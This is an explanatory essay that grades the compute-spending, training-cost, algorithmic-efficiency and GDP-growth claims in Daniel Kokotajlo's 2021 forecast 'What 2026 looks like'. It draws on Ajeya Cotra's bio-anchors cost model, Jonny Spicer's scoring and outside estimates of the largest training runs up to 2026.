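# Compute spending and economic impact in the 2021 AI forecast "What 2026 looks like", compared with the investment boom

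## The 2021 forecast and what it said about spending and growth

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is a forecast of artificial intelligence written as a story, with a part for each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. Much of the story concerns chatbots, propaganda and politics, but a good deal of it also covers what the largest AI models would cost to build, whether chipmakers could keep up, whether customers would pay, and whether AI would speed up economic growth. An investment boom in chips and data centres followed, so readers can now compare those claims with events.

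At the time, Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. He wrote the story for a workshop that he had announced in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* and ran with Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts. Participants wrote plausible histories of the future and criticised one another's. ChatGPT came out almost sixteen months after the post, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that in 2021 only researchers and a few hobbyists had talked to an AI. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team about a year after the post. He later founded the AI Futures Project and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a more widely read scenario published in 2025.

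### How Kokotajlo wrote it

"What 2026 looks like" describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, assuming that its predictions for the earlier years came true. Later predictions therefore depend on earlier ones. In the 2023 section, developers struggle to build anything bigger than their current models. In the 2024 section, they stop trying and spend their money on refining the models they have. If the first prediction is wrong, the second very likely is too, and marking both as errors counts one mistake twice. Successes can be double-counted in the same way.

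Kokotajlo's standard for each year was that he knew of no other story that was as detailed and clearly more plausible. The copy he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a day later, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021), keeps the subtitle he later dropped from the original. "Median" is used loosely here, because a story doesn't have a median the way a single quantity does. The median cost of the most expensive model, for example, is the value that the forecaster thinks the true cost is equally likely to fall above or below. A story that puts every quantity at its median is itself improbable. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

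Kokotajlo repeated the point five years later, when Clara Collier (2026) went through the story with him year by year for the magazine *Asterisk*, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He told her that he had been guessing at a plausible continuation of each year, without confidence that every detail would happen, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact dates. It therefore seems fairest to judge each claim separately by how close it came.

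### The vocabulary of AI spending

A model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A *training run* is the single long computation that sets those numbers, not including earlier experiments or later use. Researchers measure the size of a run in total *FLOP*. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so 5×10^25 FLOP is a 5 followed by 25 zeros. (The similar term FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) *Inference* is running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks.

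Two quantities fix how big the largest run can be. *Willingness to spend* is the most that a developer will pay for one training run in a given year, and *price-performance* is how many FLOP a dollar buys. Multiply them and the result is the size of the run:

largest run (FLOP) = willingness to spend ($) × price-performance (FLOP per $)

By Kokotajlo's numbers, a dollar buys 5×10^17 FLOP if a run of 5×10^25 FLOP costs $100 million, or 1×10^17 FLOP if the run costs $500 million. A third quantity, *algorithmic efficiency*, is how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. This reduction can make a model of fixed ability cheaper even if chips do not improve.

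The cost of a run also depends on the accounting method. A developer that buys chips can use them for years and for many purposes, so the *amortised cost* of a run includes only a share of the purchase price, proportional to how much of the chips' useful life the run uses. The amortised cost can be far below the price of the whole cluster.

Chips come from factories called *fabs*, which take years to build. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. The *hyperscalers* are the companies with the largest data-centre fleets: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, with Oracle sometimes counted as a fifth. AI companies often report *run-rate revenue*, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is well above its actual revenue over the past year.

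Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces in a year, and its growth accelerates when the yearly percentage increase gets larger. Economists also track *labour productivity*, which is output per hour worked, and *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain.

### The economic claims, year by year

The table lists the economic claims in *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo did not say how to judge them, so the last column gives a reasonable test for each.

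| Year | Claim | Figure given | What would count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People pay for chatbots, mostly for fun, and the world chatbot market grows faster than analysts project | More than 30% a year, from about $2 billion in 2021 | Market estimates with growth above 30% |
| 2023 | The largest models are very expensive to train | Hundreds of millions of dollars; about half a trillion parameters | A run with a cost of roughly $200 million to $1 billion |
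| 2023 | Training takes a long time | A whole year | A run of about twelve months |
| 2023 | Training absorbs a "significant fraction" of the chips that NVIDIA and others make | None | A share large enough to squeeze other buyers |
| 2023 | Revenue pays back training costs | Within a year or so | A year's revenue from a model at least equal to the cost of its run |
| 2023 | Venture capital flows into start-ups, though most of their apps do not work yet | None | A clear rise in funding ahead of useful products |
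| 2024 | Nobody trains anything substantially bigger | Largest run about 5×10^25 FLOP | A largest run near that figure and near the 2023 record |
| 2024 | Hype fades and growth in chatbot users slows | None | Slower growth in users than the year before |
| 2024 | The chip shortage starts to ease because of new fabs, with demand still strong | None | Shorter waits for AI chips, and new fabs in production |
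| 2024 | China and the US fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, without slowing hardware much | None | Controls in force, and price-performance near its earlier trend |
| 2024 | Any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect | None | No clear AI effect in output statistics |
| 2025 | A model of given ability costs far less to train than in 2020 | Ten times less compute, at a tenth of the price: $1 billion becomes $10 million | A hundredfold fall in cost over five years |
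| 2026 | AI assistants work for serious economic tasks and earn good money | None | Heavy paid use in ordinary work |
| 2026 | Chatbots have a mass public | Hundreds of millions of regular users | User counts in that range |
| 2026 | AI start-ups multiply and the stock market is "going crazy about them" | None | A large rise in AI-related shares |
| 2026 | A new chip shortage begins while capital pours in and fabs go up | None | Demand ahead of supply again, after an easing |
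| 2026 | AI has not accelerated world GDP growth, although automation costs some workers their jobs | None | World growth within its usual range |

Even the claims with figures take some judgment to score. The forecast gives "something like" 5×10^25 FLOP for a quantity whose record can multiply within a couple of years. An estimate that misses by a factor of two is good and one that misses by a factor of ten is poor, but the cutoff is a matter of taste. The payback claim mentions only revenue, and a developer can take in more from a model than its training run cost and still lose heavily, because it must also pay for inference, staff and the next run. The predicted fall in costs by 2025 combines a tenfold improvement in algorithms with a tenfold improvement in price-performance. The total could be right even if both factors were wrong, since a thirtyfold gain in algorithms and a threefold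 gain in price-performance would give nearly the same result. Kokotajlo adapted both factors from a cost model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and added that he expected willingness to spend to be a bit lower than she did.

The claims without figures are harder to prove wrong. "Capital is pouring in" could describe $50 billion a year or $500 billion. Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that his predictions about chip supply were "insufficiently quantitative" for anyone to judge properly how wrong or right they were. The story gives no figures for data-centre construction, total investment in AI or the revenue of AI companies. Readers can judge whether he underestimated the inputs only from the cost and size of the largest run and the remark about willingness to spend.

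### The growth claim and the edit of 7 August

The first version of the post did not mention world output, even though Kokotajlo's introduction quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asking for a story that was specific about world GDP in every year. Rohin Shah, who wrote a digest of AI safety research called the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted a draft summary in the comments. He described the story as a set of qualitative details and gave world GDP and the compute of the most expensive model as examples of what it did not forecast. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the story to be more quantitative and that he ought to make clear that nothing interesting was happening to world GDP in it. On 7 August, a day after publishing the post, he added the lines on output and the figure of 5×10^25 FLOP. Another reader asked what GDP growth looked like in the story and got the same answer.

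Kokotajlo added the lines about growth within a day of publication, too soon to benefit from hindsight, so they are as much a 2021 forecast as the rest. The growth claim was also not a throwaway remark, because Kokotajlo took a definite position in response to a critic who had pointed out a gap.

In December 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that a "point of no return", after which people could do little to reduce the risks from AI, could come before world growth rose noticeably. He reasoned that growth lags behind new AI abilities because companies must first design and test products, build factories and displace established firms. He also argued that AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up a whole economy, whereas one very capable system could wield political power even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.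 As a historical parallel, he noted that European powers dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world growth only picked up in earnest around 1850. Kokotajlo called these arguments inconclusive and allowed that growth might come first. In one scenario in the essay, world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%.

In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo explained that when he wrote it, his median date for very advanced AI was around 2029, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. Someone who expects AI to matter little would also predict ordinary growth in 2026, so growth figures up to that year are not evidence for one view over the other.

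Kokotajlo told Collier that he had predicted no GDP growth due to AI in 2026, and cited this as a sign that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. But his written claim was narrower. He wrote that the new products "haven't accelerated world GDP growth yet", just as the internet had not. Building data centres could add to one country's output, even measurably, without changing the growth rate of the world economy, in which case his prediction would be right as written but wrong as he remembered it. In the 2024 line, he allows for some effect and denies only that anyone could detect it.

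### Spicer's scoring

The most systematic attempt to grade the story so far is Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a LessWrong post from 24 February 2025. Jonny Spicer went through the parts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and listed everything that looked like a meaningful prediction, including items as vague as "the hype is building". Each got two scores, on scales that the research group Arb had devised for grading famous futurists. Correctness runs from 0 to 2: 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

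- 1: already generally known
- 2: expert consensus
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: above trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score with a maximum of 10. The difficulty scale is especially useful for judging the growth claim, because world growth had gone a long time without a lasting acceleration. Predicting that this would continue should earn little credit on its own, but it is more interesting alongside a forecast of soaring share prices and a scramble for chips.

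Spicer rated 7 of 9 predictions for 2022 as totally correct, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Spicer rated one prediction as totally wrong for 2022, one for 2023 and five for 2024. Accuracy fell in later years, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the previous year's.

Spicer's printed totals contain errors. Spicer counted 19 predictions as correct, 8 as partly correct and 6 as wrong, out of 35, but these add up to 33, a total Spicer also gives elsewhere in the post. The yearly rows add up to 19, 9 and 7, which makes 35. A commenter noticed the error in the columns but proposed a total of 37, which is also wrong. Spicer reported a mean correctness of 1.43, but the yearly rows give (19 × 2 + 9 × 1) / 35, or about 1.34. These errors don't change the main finding that a little over half the predictions were fully correct.

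A bigger limitation is that the judgements were loose. Spicer spent roughly an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and did a quick web search when a case was especially unclear. Eli Lifland commented on the first scores, and Spicer changed several, but Lifland did not review them all carefully. Spicer also overlooked the one economic claim that Kokotajlo had explicitly labelled a prediction, that the chatbot market would grow faster. Spicer found it only after having an AI model search the same text.

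The scoring stops at 2024, so it leaves out the hundredfold fall in training costs and everything in the 2026 part, including the growth claim. The nearest equivalent for the later years is the interview with Collier, in which Kokotajlo assessed his own forecast.

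## The cost assumptions behind the forecast

For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo adapted a cost model that Ajeya Cotra had built while she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She released the model in 2020 in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as a model whose many running copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

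In one half of her report, Cotra estimated how much compute the training run would need with 2020 methods, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The medians for these comparisons range from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. In the other half, she projected how much compute developers could afford each year up to 2100. Kokotajlo's cost figures draw only on this projection, so objections to the comparisons with the brain and evolution don't affect them.

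### Cotra's three factors

The projection has three factors, and they multiply:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two give the size of the run in ordinary FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency converts that into the FLOP a developer would have needed for the same result in 2020. Efficiency is set to 1 in 2020 and reaches 2 when the same result takes half as much compute.

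| Factor | Cotra's starting value | Cotra's growth rate | Multiple per year | Kokotajlo's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | Doubles every 2 years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | 1.41 | A bit lower |
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10^17 in 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32 | About 50% faster |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 in 2020 | Doubles every 2 to 3.5 years | 1.22 to 1.41 | About 50% faster |

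Cotra's growth rate for spending starts in 2025 because she expected spending to rise much faster before then. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her as thinking it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. For later years she worked backwards from 2040, when she reasoned that an AI company could put hundreds of billions of dollars into a single project, leaving about $100 billion for the final training run.

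Her case for cheaper chips implies an improvement of about 144-fold over 20 years, which *Transformative AI and Compute* splits into three factors. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3 and chip designs suited to deep learning a factor of 6. The other factor of 8 comes from economies of scale and slower product cycles, which let chipmakers spread their research costs over more sales.

The efficiency rate had the weakest support, and Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, the landmark classifier of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate in her model because,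 she argued, researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, while progress on something as broad as transformative AI should come more slowly. When she first shared the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers in general were still in flux.

### From a billion dollars to ten million

Kokotajlo's calculation for 2025 leaves out spending. It applies a tenfold gain in each of the other two factors, which lowers the figure from $1 billion in 2020 to $10 million.

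Cotra's figure of 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2025 implies 10^17 in 2020, two doublings earlier. At that price, a billion dollars would have paid for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly 300 times as large as GPT-3's. Getting the same result in 2025 takes 10^25 FLOP, which costs $10 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

A tenfold gain over five years is about 1.58-fold a year. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 2.5-fold a year, so the cost of a given model halves every nine months.

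These numbers fit Kokotajlo's description of them as about 50% faster than Cotra's. At her rate, price-performance doubles twice in five years, so 50% more doublings would make three, an eightfold gain. Her efficiency rates imply between 1.4 and 2.5 doublings in the same period, and 50% more would give a 4-fold to 13-fold gain. Ten is a reasonable round number for both gains. At Cotra's rates, the billion-dollar model would still have cost between $44 million and $93 million in 2025.

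Kokotajlo's lower spending figure affects the size of the largest run. Cotra's starting values imply a run of 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025, eight times the 5×10^25 FLOP that Kokotajlo gave as the record in 2024. He therefore expected developers to spend less than she did and to get more from each dollar.

### How fast compute got cheaper

John Crox's 2025 post *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* uses Epoch AI's data to update a forecasting model that the researcher Tom Davidson built on Cotra's. The post puts the improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI hardware at roughly 35% to 60% a year, which compounds to between 4.5-fold and 10.5-fold over five years. Cotra's 32% a year is just below that range and Kokotajlo's 58% is near the top of it, so tenfold cheaper compute was an optimistic but possible guess.

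Kokotajlo attributed the fall in price to ordinary hardware progress combined with chips specialised for AI training. Cotra had expected specialisation to bring a one-off gain within five to ten years. In the passages Hadshar quotes, Cotra allows a factor of about 3 for chips that use fewer resources to move data, and a factor of about 2 for arithmetic on 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. If both gains had fully arrived by 2025, ordinary progress would have needed to add only a further factor of 1.7.

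The level of price-performance is harder to pin down than its growth. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar, for three reasons:

- NVIDIA's A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used as her reference.
- Large companies paid two to three times less for compute than the rental price she had assumed.
- Training runs now achieved about half of a chip's maximum speed, where she had assumed a third.

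The discount for large companies does not affect Kokotajlo's calculation, because big buyers presumably got it in 2020 as well, so it cancels out. The better chip and the better use of it do count as progress, and together they give a 3-fold to 4.5-fold improvement, although the V100 was already the older of the two chips when Cotra wrote.

Other forecasters were more pessimistic than Cotra. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, included superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 was 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar. The gap is partly because the tournament asked about retail prices. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate of actual price-performance had exceeded both forecasts by 2023.

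### How fast methods improved

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform and how much compute went into them, and developers often keep the compute figures secret.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks and fitted them all to a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

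C = k × log F + b

The term *k* is how much ability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama series, where the methods and data stay the same and only the compute varies. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore match last year's ability with about a sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

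Sixfold progress each year compounds to nearly 8,000-fold over five years, whereas Kokotajlo expected 10-fold. But the sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama generations give 5-fold and 4-fold a year. Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, but Ho and colleagues say they trust that result less. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

A simpler comparison covers almost exactly the years in Kokotajlo's calculation. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two took the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The essay uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to produce the same improvement. It arrives at an efficiency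 gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,100-fold over five years.

Even the bottom of this range is three times what Kokotajlo expected. Combined with the slowest measured improvement in chips, it cuts the cost about 140-fold, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs about $7 million in 2025. His $10 million estimate was slightly too high even on these least favourable figures.

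### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of efficiency gains differ widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a rate that the Epoch AI essay lists as 3-fold a year. The essay's own best guess, which includes gains from the later stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

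| Estimate or assumption | Gain per year | The same rate for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.2 to 1.4 | 2.7 to 5.7 |
| Kokotajlo's assumption | 1.58 | 10 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 | 13 |
| Epoch AI's 2022 estimate, as Hadshar reports it | 2.5 | 100 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 240 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 7,800 |
| Epoch AI essay's best guess | 10 | 100,000 |
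| MIRI | 16 to 60 | More than 1 million |

The last column only compounds each annual rate over five years. A rate measured over two or three recent years may not hold that long, and the largest results are hard to believe. The Epoch AI essay checks a 10-fold annual rate in the same way, by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs do not look very different.

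Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Hernandez and Brown measured progress in reaching a standard of image classification that was already seven years old at the end of their data. Researchers have used up most of the easy improvements on such an old, simple task, while more remain to be found at the frontier of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three estimates of about 3-fold to 4-fold a year describe quite different things, despite their similar values. Two concern the compute for training, whereas the third starts from prices and divides out the falling cost of hardware.

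The estimate also depends on the choice of models. MIRI's method draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 heavily influence the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some level of ability, the next model to reach it looks like a large advance in efficiency. Ho and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the other direction, getting 6-fold a year by following the most capable models and 9-fold by following the most efficient ones.

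Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. Developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to text written by other models. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent model's ability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the parent, so some of the measured efficiency comes from compute counted under another model. Kokotajlo similarly attributed his tenfold saving to data curation and to active learning, in which the training process selects the examples worth learning from. He seems to have identified the right cause but underestimated its effect.

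Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, with an LSTM, the type that transformers replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, though the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that advantage came from two changes, the move to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so only the correction falls within Kokotajlo's five years.

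Kokotajlo's calculation is hard to test even in principle, because nobody has trained a 10^26 FLOP model with 2020 methods to see how good it would be. Such a model would have cost a billion dollars in 2020. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b uses training runs roughly 300 times smaller. If the advantage of newer methods grows with the size of the run, the comparison understates the saving on Kokotajlo's hypothetical model.

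His calculation covered only the compute needed "to pre-train a giant model". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, and post-training then shapes the model's answers and reasoning. The ability scores in most recent estimates reflect both stages, so some of the measured gain comes from post-training. That is a reason to give more weight to the lower figures.

The statistics could also be badly wrong. A 2024 study that the essay's author worked on estimated that efficiency tripled each year, but it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. At that extreme, efficiency would improve by about 13% a year, less than even Cotra assumed. Such slow progress is hard to reconcile with how far gpt-oss-20b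 outperforms GPT-3 on the same compute, unless its developers tuned it very closely to the test.

Finally, the three factors in Cotra's equation may not be independent. Whitfill and colleagues model compute spending as an input to algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test ideas. If so, a forecaster who underestimates spending will tend to underestimate efficiency too. In Kokotajlo's story, developers stop building bigger models in 2024 while efficiency keeps improving steadily, which is harder to sustain if efficiency gains depend on spending.

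### Alexander's verdict on Cotra

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked why a forecast with such good premises had produced a date that now looked some twenty years too late. Using Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data, he found that Cotra had come close on both spending and chip prices. She had ignored that training runs were getting longer, which he considered a reasonable simplification. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year and he put at 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while 200% annual growth multiplies it by 243.

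Alexander puts overall growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. The 3.6 figure overstates their forecasts. Cotra's rates from 2025 onwards multiply to at most 2.6-fold a year, and Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's model.

However, Alexander probably attributes too much to this one error. He writes that Davidson's model points to 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's post, those numbers alone move the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a separate, much more speculative estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate.

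Kokotajlo started from the same spreadsheet as other forecasters. He later recalled changing each parameter to a value he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. For efficiency, he mostly reversed the discount that Cotra had applied to Hernandez and Brown's result. Their unadjusted rate gives a 13-fold gain over five years, and he used 10-fold. He saw that Cotra's estimate was too cautious, but his own did not exceed the rate measured for image classifiers, and language models improved much faster.

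Kokotajlo lowered Cotra's spending estimate, which Alexander judges to have been about right. Cotra had doubts for a while, writing after technology shares fell in 2022 that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely. The superforecasters in that year's tournament expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Kokotajlo's forecast of hundreds of millions was far closer to Cotra's figure, but he had costs levelling off after 2023. According to Crox, developers' spending on training was growing by a factor of about 2.5 every year.

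## How large and costly the biggest training runs became

In Kokotajlo's story, the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 and get no bigger in 2024. Developers rarely publish the compute or cost of a run, so most figures for checking this are outside estimates based on cluster size, run length and chip speed.

### Pricing 5×10^25 FLOP

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert a run's compute into dollars with this formula:

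cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Renting the chips for a training run of 5×10^25 FLOP, Kokotajlo's figure for the largest run of 2024, would cost between $53 million and $105 million. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs up to 9.89×10^14 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.4×10^18 an hour, so the run would take about 35 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

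The A100, the previous generation, has a peak speed of 3.12×10^14 FLOP a second. The same run takes 111 million chip-hours on A100s. At illustrative rental prices of $1 and $2 per chip-hour, that costs $111 million and $223 million. A run of this size could therefore have cost "hundreds of millions" on the chips of 2021, but would be unlikely to cost that much on H100s.

Utilisation can affect the cost as much as the choice of chip does. Denain and Wu use a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. With their range of prices, this puts the cost of 5×10^25 FLOP between $60 million and $280 million.

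According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. A training run in 8-bit arithmetic therefore costs about half as much per FLOP, and counts of 8-bit and 16-bit operations aren't quite comparable.

### Renting, owning and buying

The figures so far are rental prices. A developer might instead buy 20,000 H100s at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, and expect them to last four years. These are again round numbers. The run of 5×10^25 FLOP would occupy the cluster for 73 days, or 5% of its expected life.

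| Way of counting | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Amortised: 5% of the purchase price | $40 million |
| Cloud rental at $2 an hour | $70 million |
| Purchase of the whole cluster | $800 million |

The amortised figure leaves out electricity and staff. The rental price covers the owner's electricity, maintenance and profit, so it is usually higher.

Of the three costs, only the purchase cost depends on how fast the developer wants to finish. With 40,000 chips, the run takes half as long and the purchase cost doubles to $1.6 billion. A headline about a billion-dollar training cluster and an estimate of $40 million for a run can therefore both be correct for the same model.

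The rental price is closest to what OpenAI paid. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned very little AI hardware in 2024 and bought its compute from cloud companies. Google trains on its own chips, so a rental price for its models is useful only for comparison.

### The record runs

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Length of run | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2×10^25 | About 3 months | Over $100 million (company statement) |
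| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | About 5×10^25 | Unknown | About $110 million, by the A100 calculation above |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2024 | About 3×10^25 | Unknown | About $40 million, by the H100 calculation above |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 1.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26 | 90 to 165 days | About $400 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5×10^26 | Unknown | About $500 million |
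| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 5×10^26 to 10^27 (guesses) | Unknown | $350 million to $700 million, at H100 prices |

GPT-4 is the only model whose cost figure comes from its developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that it cost more than $100 million, but he did not explain what the figure included. Outside accounts describe roughly three months of training on about 25,000 A100s. That is about 54 million chip-hours, which would have cost between $54 million and $108 million at the A100 prices above. Altman's figure is near or above the top of that range, so it may include more than the final run.

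Kokotajlo's claim about cost in 2023 was a little early. That year's largest runs cost around $100 million on the available estimates, within a factor of two of the bottom of his range. Developers were clearly spending hundreds of millions on a single run by the following year.

"What 2026 looks like" wrongly predicted that a training run would take a whole year. A year-long run of 5×10^25 FLOP needs only about 13,000 A100s or 4,000 H100s. Developers had far more chips than that and used them to finish sooner. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training time is five and a half months.

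### Was there a ceiling in 2024?

In the story, the largest training run of 2024 uses about 5×10^25 FLOP and is not substantially bigger than the largest of the year before. Judging by the models that were public at the time, this was one of Kokotajlo's best predictions. Gemini Ultra had reached about that size in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, used between 1×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, and Grok 2 falls in the same range. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists both parts of the claim among the most impressive in the forecast. Spicer first compared the figure with a model of 3.5×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the forecast size, then switched to Grok 2 at a commenter's suggestion.

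OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days after Spicer's post but had trained it in 2024. Epoch AI thinks the training probably ran from May to September. Its estimate starts from the cluster because the evidence about the hardware is better than the evidence about the total FLOP. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate suggest the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

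Multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and price gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, and the middle of each range gives about $390 million. At 40% utilisation, the same middle values give about 2.6×10^26 FLOP.

By that estimate, the largest run of 2024 was five times as big as Kokotajlo expected, with a range of about two and a half to eleven times. The other half of the claim, that nobody would train anything substantially bigger, was less accurate. GPT-4.5 took roughly five times the compute of Gemini Ultra, so at least one developer did.

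### The turn away from bigger models

Kokotajlo also wrote that companies would spend their money on fine-tuning and distilling their existing models instead of training new or bigger ones. That prediction fits 2025 rather well, at least at OpenAI.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) suggests that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

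The reason was a new use of reinforcement learning, a stage after pre-training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. In September 2024 they began releasing "reasoning models", which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering.

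Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training do the work of $200 million and $2 million. (The $200 million is only illustrative. A note to the same essay puts GPT-4.5 slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.)

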